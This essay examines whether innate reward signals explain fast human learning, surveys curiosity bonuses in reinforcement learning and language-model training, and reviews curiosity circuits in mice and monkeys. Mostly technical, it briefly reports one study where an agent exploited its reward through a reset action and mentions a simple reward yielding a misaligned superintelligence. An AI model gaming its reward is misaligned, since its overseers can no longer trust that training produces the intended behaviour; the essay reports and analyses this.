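Marblestone thinks that rewards and other training signals explain much of why humans learn fast. In *Asterisk*, he divides modern AI into architectures (how the parts of a network connect), learning rules (how errors change those connections) and training signals (what counts as an error or a success). He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but have hardly explored training signals. In his December 2025 interview with Patel, he says that researchers prefer mathematically simple signals, such as a score for predicting the next token. He likens the brain's many signals, each with its own area and stage of development, to a lot of Python code. Evolution could select a sequence of lessons that works over the childhoods of countless animals, so no individual has to discover it.

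He had proposed much of this nearly a decade earlier. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording suggested that the brain optimises cost functions, which are measures of error that learning reduces, and that these vary between brain areas and over development. They reasoned that an infant receives a huge amount of information but few corrections, so a general-purpose learner might settle on useless patterns, like Byrnes's cloud-watching AGI, or learn the useful ones in the wrong order. A well-chosen series of cost functions could solve both problems. For example, an area that will recognise faces might begin by learning to detect two dots above a line. Later, signals from areas that process social rewards could train it to tell expressions apart.

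The *Asterisk* essay also describes a computer model of one such sequence, published by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in 2012. The modelled infant starts with an innate detector for events in which one thing makes another move, and it labels whatever caused the movement a "hand". An innate face detector finds the eyes, and because people tend to look towards hands, the infant can use the hands to learn which way a person is looking. Knowing where people look then helps it learn by imitation. The genome would have to specify only the two crude detectors.

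Patel argues that evolution could have passed on reward functions through the genome, but not a fully trained network, because the genome is too small. Its roughly three billion letters would fit in less than a gigabyte, and only some of them concern the brain, whereas a leading language model takes up terabytes. Each reward function might take a single line of code, and a thousand lines need very little space. Marblestone agrees. But a good learning algorithm can also be compact, and would fit in the genome just as easily.

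Marblestone doesn't rule out that the brain has a better algorithm. In the interview with Patel, he suggests that the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, while a language model natively predicts only what comes next. If so, people would have an advantage that doesn't come from reward. The 2016 paper also included specialised structures, such as memory systems, among its three main hypotheses. Marblestone admits he hasn't really worked on AI since language models took off.

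### Sutskever on emotions and value functions

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, had discussed some of the same questions a month earlier in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He had read about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

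Sutskever thought that emotions might act something like a value function, which estimates how well things will go from here, as opposed to a reward for what has already happened. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong, whereas a language model that gets one score at the end of a long attempt learns nothing until then. Sutskever guessed that evolution hard-coded how emotions influence the human value function, and that people may need this to be effective. He thought that emotions might be simple enough for researchers to map, and added, "I think it would be cool to do." Sutskever helped create modern language models, so AI developers might well be interested in such a map.

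He couldn't explain how evolution made people care about their social standing, the puzzle Marblestone illustrates with the admired scientist. He considered whether evolution could have made the brain care about activity at a fixed location in the cortex, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions on the other side. Marblestone later told Patel that Byrnes's thought assessors could be the answer.

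Even so, Sutskever didn't conclude that reward explains human learning. He told Patel that an AI could do anything without a value function that it could do with one, only more slowly. He thought the more fundamental difference was that people generalise much better than models do. Evolution may have helped them a great deal with seeing and moving, which their ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. But it can't have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming, and they learn those well too. He took this as a sign that people might "just have better machine learning, period".

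This is a problem for a theory that relies on many specific rewards. Marblestone could reply that playfulness, or the wish to impress a teacher, helps with any subject. But those are general drives, and a person might need only a few of them.

### Why a stronger case means a greater risk

The stronger Marblestone's case is, the more serious the dual-use worry becomes. If people learn quickly because of a thousand lines of reward code, a map that revealed those lines would help any AI company train its models on less data. That saving would be worth a lot, since Patel reports that the firms supplying expert examples and training tasks already earn billions of dollars a year. Advocates of mapping can't consistently claim that it would show AI researchers why people learn quickly and that publishing it wouldn't advance AI capabilities.

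Marblestone doesn't go quite that far. In his interview with Patel, he says that an AI that wanted only to make paperclips probably wouldn't be stupid. The drives needed for competence, such as curiosity and an interest in others, seem to him "pretty minimal", and a system that starts from a trained language model might need even less. Speaking for Byrnes, he says that most of the reason to understand the steering subsystem is to make AI safe. He can believe this and still think that AI researchers have neglected training signals, as long as richer signals speed up learning without being necessary. In that case, a map could still help AI developers.

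### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes doesn't think rewards explain the speed of human learning either. In the comments on a post from December 2025, a reader objected to the idea that humans have "magically" better reward functions than machines. Byrnes replied that he had never held that view. He thinks people can do many things that language models can't, such as founding and running innovative companies, "but not because of their reward functions". He added that a quite simple reward function would be enough for a misaligned superintelligence far more capable than humans or today's models. He thinks AI is missing a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

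This view fits how reinforcement learning works, though it is also convenient for someone who wants the drive circuits mapped. Byrnes describes the reward function as a tiny part of an agent's code with a massive influence on what the agent ends up doing. For instance, AlphaZero could become an expert at losing with the same learning algorithm if it were rewarded for losing. A 300-page reinforcement learning textbook may have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to learn from it.

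His example of running a company is about AI in late 2025, and such claims go out of date quickly. In November 2025, Sutskever complained that models would fix one bug by adding a second, then bring back the first when told about the second. Coding systems have improved a lot since then. Patel thinks recent progress in AI has come mainly from more and better data, and he sees no clear sign that models have become much more sample-efficient. If he is right, AI can gain many abilities without human-like rewards, even though it still learns them inefficiently.

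David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, share Byrnes's view that a simple reward could be enough. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes their suggestion that a single signal, such as profit or exam results, might produce broadly capable intelligence if an agent optimised it effectively enough, because even a simple goal in a complex world can require many skills. The argument doesn't establish how long this would take. Natural selection optimised only for reproductive success, and it took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first vertebrates to humans. A simple reward might therefore be enough for superintelligence, but a richer one might get there sooner.

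### Learning to drive

People on both sides use the example of a teenager learning to drive. Sutskever says this takes ten hours of practice, Patel says about twenty and Byrnes says thirty. Byrnes contrasts this with the dozens of experts, fifteen years and $5 billion it takes to teach an AI. Self-driving cars now carry passengers on public roads, so the example is about how much practice, time and money learning to drive takes, not whether a machine can do it.

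Much of the difference in learning speed comes from things other than reward. A sixteen-year-old learning to drive has already spent years learning how objects move and how people behave. Patel thinks self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much training data, even counting all those years. Evolution has also helped with perception. Sutskever told Patel that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time in his parents' house. Engineers have spent more than a century adapting roads, signs and vehicles to human abilities. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that many early motorists were experienced adults and still did things that would seem insane today.

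A video game experiment shows how much prior knowledge can matter. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple platform game, either in its normal form or with its objects disguised, so that a ladder no longer looked like a ladder. The goal was the same in every version. When the researchers hid the main visual clues together, the average time to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty.

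Rewards play some part in learning to drive, since a teenager is afraid of crashing and may be embarrassed in front of the instructor. An engineer can write a penalty for collisions in a line or two of code, but it is harder to give a machine the teenager's ability to notice, well before any collision, that the car is drifting or that the last turn was clumsy. Sutskever calls this ability the teenager's value function, and thinks that human value functions are remarkably robust. But evolution can't have prepared a value function for driving. If the teenager's sense of good driving comes from years of learning about the world, it depends on the learning algorithm as well as on innate drives.

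Byrnes accepts that a person's thirty hours of practice should not be compared directly with a self-driving company's data. He proposes a fairer test, in which a learning program spends the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then gets thirty hours in a car. He argues that no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive this way, because that would have been far easier for the car companies than what they did. But even if he is right, the result doesn't show whether the algorithm or the reward function is responsible. A person's innate drives influence what they look at and practise for eighteen years, and a program with the same learning algorithm as a person but worse drives might waste that time.

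### Experiments that change only the reward

To measure what reward contributes, researchers can keep the agent and its environment fixed and change only the reward. They know that this can affect the speed of learning, and a technique called reward shaping shows why. Suppose that Φ(s) is a number for how promising a situation s is. Each time the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, the designer adds a bonus of

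F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on future rewards. When the agent adds up its discounted bonuses over a long run, each later situation's Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. Only −Φ for the starting situation remains. Every strategy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best strategy is still the best. But the agent now gets feedback at every step, so it can find that strategy sooner.

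Φ is difficult to choose because an ideal choice would be an accurate value function, which is much of what the agent is trying to learn. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the design of such functions as an open problem that takes extensive manual search. Evolution had time for a long search, but it could select only rewards that had helped earlier generations.

Programs can also search for rewards automatically. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) builds on a framework that defines the best internal reward for a particular agent and environment as the one that helps the agent learn to score highest on the real task. All agents have limited computing power, memory or experience, and a good internal reward can partly make up for this. The framework supports Marblestone's idea that evolution found rewards to help animals learn within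 one lifetime. It also suggests that an agent with fewer limits would need less help. Developers can run a program through thousands of simulated years, so the rewards an animal needs might be useful to a machine but not necessary.

More recent experiments show that automatic search can work well. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes one in which researchers had language models write reward functions as code, then improved the code by evolutionary search. These rewards outperformed human experts' on most of the tasks. In another experiment, rewards learned over many simulated lifetimes also worked for other kinds of agents and in altered environments. If biological drives transferred as easily, a company could use them without copying the brain's learning algorithm. But if automatic search can find good rewards, the company may not need the biological ones. Outperforming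 an expert's reward function is also a much smaller gain than learning a thousand times faster.

Automatic search doesn't remove the risk that an agent will exploit its reward. In an earlier study by the same researchers, an agent given a reward based on satiation found a way to obtain it through a reset action.

AI companies already train language models with many specific signals. Patel describes experts writing separate marking schemes for skills such as formatting documents or drafting legal filings. These schemes have made the models more capable, but apparently not much more sample-efficient. This counts a little against Marblestone's view, though he could object that marking schemes are the wrong kind of signal. A marking scheme for a legal filing tests a finished skill, whereas an infant's attraction to faces prepares it to learn many other things.

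### What would settle the question

*The Trap of the Three Buckets* (2026), a blog post, states Marblestone's hypothesis precisely enough to test. In this version, humans and language models are broadly similar learners, and differ mainly in that humans have a richer training signal. If that is true, giving an existing learner the richer signal should close most of the gap between them.

Researchers could raise artificial agents in a simulated world with objects, tools and more knowledgeable companions. Some agents would use a standard learning algorithm and others the best available brain-inspired one. Within each group, one set of agents would get a simple reward for completing tasks. A second set would also get a sequence of signals modelled on human infancy. A third would get the same signals at the wrong times, to check whether the order matters or any extra feedback helps. After equal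 amounts of experience, all the agents would learn skills that evolution didn't prepare humans for, such as algebra or driving, and the researchers would count how many examples each agent needed.

If the infant-like signals cut that number a thousandfold with either algorithm, Marblestone's view would look right. Byrnes's view would look right if the signals only halved the number and changing the algorithm made a far larger difference. If the signals helped only the brain-inspired learners, a map of the drive circuits would do little to speed up AI until someone had the right algorithm.

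The main obstacle is that nobody has a list of the brain's signals. If the experiment failed, the researchers might have guessed the wrong ones, so a failure would be weaker evidence against Marblestone's view than a success would be for it. The researchers could search automatically for better signals, provided they also reported how much experience the search used. But a clear success would show AI developers how to build agents that learn faster, whether or not anyone had mapped the circuits.

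## Curiosity as machine learning already builds it

Byrnes thinks an agent needs curiosity early in its training, when it has no other reason to explore. Engineers have been writing versions of curiosity into software since about 1990, so a map of the brain circuits behind it would be less useful to them than if they couldn't supply that drive themselves. The best-known test of how well these versions work is an old video game.

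### Why rare rewards defeat a learner

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. A reinforcement learner that starts by pressing buttons at random learns nothing until it happens to earn points. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimate that random play earns about one reward every half a million steps.

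The problem gets worse very quickly as rewards get further away. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. With 40 choices, it succeeds about once in a trillion. In Montezuma's Revenge, even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between some rewards, although many of those steps leave room for error.

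Salimans and Chen got round this by starting their agent at chosen points in a recording of a successful game. That works only if somebody has already succeeded. A curiosity bonus needs no recording. At each step t the agent receives

r_t = e_t + i_t

where e_t is the reward from the game and i_t is a bonus that the agent's own program calculates. The rest of the design lies in how to calculate i_t.

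### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a situation before:

i = β / √N(s)

Here s is the situation, N(s) is the number of visits to it, and β is a constant that sets the weight of novelty relative to points. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The square root comes from statistics, where uncertainty about an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

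In a video game, exactly the same screen rarely appears twice, so raw counts are almost useless. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with an estimate. They used a program that judges how probable each screen is, given all the screens so far. If it gives a screen the probability ρ, and would give it ρ′ after seeing it once more, the estimated count is

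N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

N̂ is about 1 if one more sighting raises the probability from 1% to 2%, which means the screen was nearly new, and about 99 if the probability rises only to 1.01%. Within 50 million frames, an agent given a bonus based on this estimate learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run later scored 6,600 points, while most earlier published agents had averaged close to zero.

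### Rewarding surprise

Another kind of bonus rewards the agent when its predictions fail. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used

i_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

where s_{t+1} is the situation that follows the agent's action, φ(s_{t+1}) is a list of numbers summarising that situation, and φ̂(s_{t+1}) is the agent's prediction of the list. The double bars measure the distance between the two lists, and η sets the size of the bonus.

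The agent's curiosity depends on what the summary includes. An agent that tried to predict every pixel would keep making errors on leaves moving in the wind. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the summary on a side task, which was to work out from two successive views what action the agent had taken between them. Moving leaves don't help with that task, so the summary tends to leave them out. In a nine-room virtual maze with a single reward at the end, agents that started far from the goal needed the curiosity bonus to find it. Another agent, with curiosity as its only reward, got through a large part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

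In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) then trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The better version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, although the scores were not used in its training. In Breakout, for example, the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and the pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as more of them disappear. Losing brings back the familiar full wall, so a curious agent tries to stay alive.

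Burda and colleagues suggest that this worked partly because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. An AGI learning about the physical world couldn't count on a designer to put interesting things in useful places. In a few games, the curious agent still did worse than random play.

### Static, an empty room and a maze

Prediction-error bonuses have a well-known weakness called the "noisy TV" problem. Suppose an agent can watch random static on a screen, sit in an empty room or explore a maze. The table gives invented prediction errors for each option.

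| Activity | Error at first | Error after practice | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sitting in the empty room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploring the maze | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the bonus equals the error, the agent earns 1.0 per visit to the static and at most 0.8 per visit to the maze, so it watches the static. It never stops, because the static never becomes predictable. Practice makes the maze less attractive, eventually lowering the bonus there to 0.3 per visit.

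A learning-progress bonus rewards the improvement:

i = E_before − E_after

where E_before is the agent's error on something before a new piece of experience and E_after is its error on the same thing afterwards. Static and the empty room now earn nothing, and the maze earns 0.5 in total, so the agent chooses the maze. Once its error stops falling, the maze earns nothing either, and the agent is free to leave. It does have to try each activity before it can find out which one teaches it anything.

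Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, uses almost the same contrast. He argues that a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring, because a learner can't get any better at predicting either. Rewarding learning progress also avoids Byrnes's dark-room objection to a pure drive to reduce prediction errors. Schmidhuber dates his first program with a learning-progress reward to 1991. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later studied such rewards for robots. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes one type in their classification, in which the reward is proportional to the improvement in a robot's predictions.

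The summary that Pathak and colleagues trained protects an agent from some noisy TVs, but it fails if the agent holds the remote control. The picture then depends on the agent's actions, so the summary includes it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes this failure as part of the history of the problem. Rewarding learning progress would deal with it, but in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no way to measure progress with a practical amount of computation.

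### Scores in Montezuma's Revenge

A cheaper way to avoid the problem is random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced. Its bonus is

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where x is the current screen. The network f has random connections that never change, and it turns each screen into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to copy f's output on the screens that the agent has seen. Its copies are good for familiar screens and poor for unfamiliar ones, so a large error means that the screen is new. The agent never has to predict a random event, because f always gives the same output for the same screen.

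Burda and colleagues tested RND on six Atari games with rare rewards. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. Most runs used 128 copies of a game at once and nearly two billion frames in all, which is about a year of continuous play at normal speed. These were the mean scores:

| Game | No bonus | Next-screen error | RND | Average human |
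|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the next-screen bonus did much worse than the one with no bonus because it ran into the noisy-TV problem. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's last action at random. Near the boundary between two rooms, the agent couldn't predict which room its next step would leave it in, so it spent its time going back and forth.

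RND was the first method to beat the average human at this game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal memory. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and finished the first level once, with a score of 17,500. But RND made little or no difference in three of the six games, and people scored far higher than RND in Private Eye, Solaris and Pitfall!.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, has since surpassed these scores. It searches for high-scoring sequences of moves and then trains an agent to imitate them.

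Learning progress has also become practical. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network to estimate how large the agent's error on a given event would have been before its latest update, then subtract the current error from that estimate. Their agent began scoring in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million. They also tested it on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. With a source of random noise added, the agent explored 67% of the possible situations, compared with 61% for the best rival. Without the noise, it explored 77%, compared with 91% for the best rival. Resistance to distraction seems to reduce exploration when there are no distractions, and Hou and colleagues still call the noisy TV an open problem.

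They took their inspiration from a 2021 study which found that people track their own learning progress as they explore. So research on humans did help, but it was behavioral research, and the basic idea was already thirty years old.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

A similar problem now arises when developers train language models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a maths problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If every attempt fails, there is no successful approach to reinforce. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that training on accuracy alone weakens exploration, so performance levels off or falls.

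Researchers have responded by adapting the older bonuses. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists attempts that use RND, reward uncertainty, or score how far an answer differs in meaning from others. *ExTra* (2026), for instance, compares each answer with the model's six most recent correct answers to the same question.

Simply adding a bonus can harm a model's performance. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Ordinary training raised its average accuracy on five tests from 43.4% to 45.6%. With an RND bonus, even one given only for correct answers, it reached 45.1%. The loss in maths is tiny, but the bonus also lowered the model's scores on tests of general abilities to below where they had started. Punjwani and Goldblum attribute this to the maths reward, which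 covers only a small part of what the model knows, so training can't repair damage elsewhere.

They got better results by keeping curiosity out of the model they meant to use. Their method works in rounds:

1. They train one or more copies of the model as explorers, with a novelty bonus.
2. They discard wrong, rambling and repetitive answers, and keep the shortest good answer to each problem.
3. They train a separate student model to imitate those answers, and then train it further with a reward for correctness alone.
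4. The student becomes the starting point for the next round.

With the same number of reinforcement-learning updates, the student reached 51.8%. Ordinary training for four times as long reached only 47.3%. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the student solved 83% and the model with ordinary training solved 75%. Some of the gain may come from the repeated filtering and imitation rather than the novelty bonus. When Punjwani and Goldblum replaced RND with two other measures of novelty, accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points and stayed above that of ordinary training, so the precise formula for curiosity seems not to matter much for this purpose.

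Other approaches have worked without a separate explorer. *CDE* (2025) reports consistent gains in maths from a bonus within a single training run. CDE bases this bonus on how unlikely the model finds its own answer and how much several estimates of the answer's value disagree, according to *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026). In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) score sets of answers jointly for accuracy and variety, and found that their models solved more problems when given several attempts.

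The evidence is thinner for agents that act over many steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a test on agents that answer questions by searching for documents. Each agent got a bonus if it retrieved a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. A plain reward for the right answer expanded the agents' abilities more. The suggested reason is that the original model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, which left little for a bonus to add. However, a hardware conflict ended the bonus run at the eighth of ten planned passes through the data, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

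*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) reports more success with agents that operate software through its screens and buttons. It measures novelty by how much of the program's code the agent has caused to run, which is convenient because the computer can record this exactly, with no random noise. The agent explored better than others built on openly available models, and about as deeply as one proprietary model.

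The agents that explored mazes and games did so in simulation, where failure damages no hardware. A physical robot would be more expensive to train if its curiosity reward counted falls as surprising, because falls can damage it.

### What engineers still lack

Engineers can already reward novelty, surprise and learning progress with short formulas, none of which came from a map of the brain. For curiosity, then, the simple version of the premise that engineers can't already supply the drive is false. If an agent needs curiosity only to get started, as Byrnes suspects, one of these formulas may be enough. The document-search experiment also fits Marblestone's guess that a system built on a trained language model would need less.

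The formulas don't determine what an agent should be curious about. Rewarding learning progress keeps an agent away from static, but not from the endless patterns of Rule 110. Those patterns have real structure, so the agent could keep getting better at predicting them without learning anything useful. Tests in Atari games don't reveal this problem, because almost everything new in an Atari game has something to do with the game. Developers can reward a narrower kind of novelty, such as new code coverage in a program, but then they have chosen what the agent should be curious about. Whether the brain's novelty circuits contain a better rule is a separate question.

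Deciding when to stop is only partly solved. A learning-progress bonus fades when the agent's error stops falling, but the agent can't tell whether it has learned all there is or is merely stuck. The RND bonus also fades as screens become familiar, yet Burda and colleagues noticed that their agent kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull once it had collected all the points it could get reliably. They suspected that such dangerous moments stayed rare in its experience and so kept earning a bonus. Punjwani and Goldblum reduce the weight on novelty from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds, on a schedule fixed in advance. Memory also matters. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes bonuses that compare a situation with everything the agent has ever seen from bonuses that start afresh with each attempt, and argues that novelty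 depends on the agent's history as well as on what is in front of it.

Long-term exploration is harder still. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The final room is behind two of the doors, so the player must save two keys and leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. The RND agent rarely did this. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus was enough for short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not for plans that span a whole level.

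A better drive might not fix that. A person saves the keys because they expect more locked doors, and that depends more on knowledge and planning than on a stronger drive for novelty. If the missing part is the ability to plan, it belongs to the learning algorithm, and we shouldn't expect to find it in a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

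## What brain circuits for curiosity could add

Existing formulas can make an agent seek novelty, but its developers still have to decide which novelties it should explore and when it should move on. Animals make both choices fairly well. If a map of their drive circuits showed how, engineers would gain a method they can't yet write themselves. Neuroscientists have been tracing curiosity circuits in monkeys and mice since at least 2009, so there are some results for judging whether such a map would help.

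### Behaviours that go by the name of curiosity

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of curiosity, and experiments on it measure different things. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven exploration* (2023), separate novelty, which depends on how often an animal has met something before, from surprise, which depends on what it expected at that moment. They compare a string of letters that repeats AAAB with a random string in which A comes up three times in four. B is rarer than A in both strings, so it is more novel. But somebody who has learned the repeating pattern can predict each B. A standard measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the observer gave the event beforehand. In the random string, a B scores 2 bits and an A about 0.4, while both score zero in the repeating string once the observer has learned the pattern.

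Information-seeking need not involve anything new. A patient may phone a familiar clinic every hour for a test result that will be the same tomorrow. *Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020) points out that people and animals often want information that can't help them decide anything. Play differs from seeking either novelty or information, since a kitten will pounce on the same ball over and over. It also seems to depend partly on its own circuits. In 2023, Michael Brecht's group in Berlin reported that rats played less and responded less to tickling when the researchers silenced part of the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region.

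An animal can also react to a new thing without having looked for it. Its pupils widen and its breathing changes, but *To know or not to know?* explains that these reactions fade quickly with repetition. To choose an action because it will lead to something new, the animal must have learned what the action does.

| Behaviour | A typical test | Closest bonus in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty-seeking | Offer a new object beside a familiar one | Visit counts or RND |
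| Reaction to surprise | Present a familiar thing at an unexpected moment | Prediction error |
| Information-seeking | Let the animal find out early about a reward it can't change | Expected fall in uncertainty |
| Play | Watch young animals chase and wrestle | No standard formula |

### A pathway for investigation in mice

A mouse that walks up to something, sniffs it and bites it may be curious, hungry or hunting. In *A brain circuit for curiosity*, Ahmadlou attributes many of the field's conflicting results to this ambiguity. His group at the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience avoided the problem by letting each mouse choose freely between two things, without training it or rewarding either choice.

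Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues (2021), in *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior*, used this test to study the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus. They recorded from its neurons and also switched them on and off. One of their methods was optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then control them through an optical fibre. They traced a pathway with three stages:

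1. Neurons in the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, send an excitatory signal as exploration begins.
2. Inhibitory neurons in the middle part of the zona incerta receive the signal. How strongly they respond depends on how motivated the mouse is to investigate.
3. These neurons inhibit the periaqueductal grey, and the mouse begins to investigate closely.

*Brain Mechanism of Curiosity Unraveled*, from Neuroscience News, reports that when the researchers increased activity in the zona incerta, the mice favoured new objects and other mice over familiar objects and food. When they suppressed it, the mice investigated less deeply and for less time. *Seeking motivation and reward*, a review, adds that these manipulations changed thorough investigation but not superficial investigation. So the pathway seems to control how thoroughly a mouse examines something, and other circuits may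 be enough for a brief inspection.

Other experiments make it harder to call this a curiosity circuit. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* describes work in which inhibitory neurons of the zona incerta, acting on the same midbrain region, made mice more eager to catch prey. The mice also poked their noses into a port to have the pathway stimulated, which suggests that they liked the stimulation. The review proposes that the zona incerta drives investigation in general, and that hunting may be one form of it.

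*Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* gives a less exciting interpretation. Mice ran on a spherical treadmill or moved about freely, and the inhibitory neurons were active whenever the mice moved, whether they were exploring or working towards a goal. Destroying or manipulating the neurons changed how the mice moved but had little effect on how well they performed.

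The result doesn't refute Ahmadlou and his team, because a general movement signal wouldn't explain why a mouse prefers a new object to a familiar one. The experiments may also have involved different cells, since the zona incerta has four main sectors, each with its own chemistry (Wilt, Magnard and colleagues, 2025, *Zona incerta*). But the result does mean that activity in the zona incerta while a mouse explores is poor evidence of curiosity unless the experiment also tests what the mouse prefers.

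### Novelty-seeking in monkeys

Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues, in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (2022), separated wanting something new from reacting to it. Monkeys saw familiar objects on a screen, and looking at certain ones gave them a chance to see an object they had never seen before, though the new object brought no reward. When a monkey expected a new object, many neurons in its zona incerta became more active before its eyes moved. Everything on the screen was still familiar at that point, so the neurons couldn't have been reacting to novelty.

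The researchers then found that weak electrical stimulation of the zona incerta made the eye movements easier to trigger, and that inactivating the region reduced novelty-seeking. Washington University School of Medicine's *Study identifies brain area that controls novelty seeking* says the zona incerta controls this behaviour. The experiment supports that claim about control, but another region may generate the prediction that something new is coming. Ogasawara and colleagues found a prominent source of such predictions in the anterior ventral medial temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising and remembering objects.

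The mouse and monkey results agree well, considering how differently the two teams worked. The teams later wrote a joint review. *The zona incerta in control of novelty seeking and investigation across species* (Monosov, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2022) stresses that an animal may seek or avoid a new object depending on the context, even before it has learned whether the object is any good. Much less is known about people. Alexander Heimel, who led the mouse group, said the human zona incerta is so deep in the brain that scans have trouble measuring its activity (Medical Xpress, 2021).

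### Wanting to know about a reward in advance

In the best-known experiments on information-seeking, published in 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let thirsty monkeys choose between two coloured targets before each drink. One target led to a symbol that showed whether the drink would be large or small, and the other to an uninformative symbol. The choice didn't affect the drink, but the monkeys came to prefer the informative target. Dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of information as well as to that of a larger drink.

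Two years later, they reported something similar in the lateral habenula, a small region that influences dopamine neurons. Some of its neurons responded when a monkey unexpectedly gained or lost the chance to learn about its reward. Neuroscientists call this an information prediction error, which in its simplest form is

δ = I_received − I_expected

where I is an amount of information. If large and small drinks are equally likely, a symbol that reveals the size provides 1 bit. A monkey that has learned to expect such a symbol half the time expects 0.5 bits on average, so the symbol gives an error of +0.5 when it appears and its absence gives −0.5.

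This is close to a formula an engineer could use, but both of its parts were already familiar. Claude Shannon defined the bit in 1948, and reinforcement learning had used errors in predicted reward for decades.

Other neurons seem to handle information separately from reward. In *A neural network for information seeking*, White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found a network in monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex and basal ganglia whose activity predicts when the animal will learn about an uncertain reward. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that the size of the reward hardly affects some of this activity. They also report that only some dopamine neurons respond to novelty, whereas nearly all respond to unexpected rewards. Ogasawara and colleagues found that the habenula and many of the dopamine neurons they recorded did not govern novelty-seeking in their experiment. *Curiosity*, Monosov's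 2024 review of the primate work, also treats exploring new objects and reducing uncertainty as distinct behaviours. A team that wanted to copy the brain's circuitry for curiosity would therefore have to choose which of several circuits to copy.

A project that mapped the brain's curiosity circuits might not want to copy everything it found. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016) recorded where monkeys looked when looking earned them no reward, and compared their behaviour with simulated reinforcement learners. The monkeys searched partly to reduce their uncertainty and partly because they liked seeing signs of a coming reward. The second motive is a preference for good news, which would be a serious fault in a machine meant to do science.

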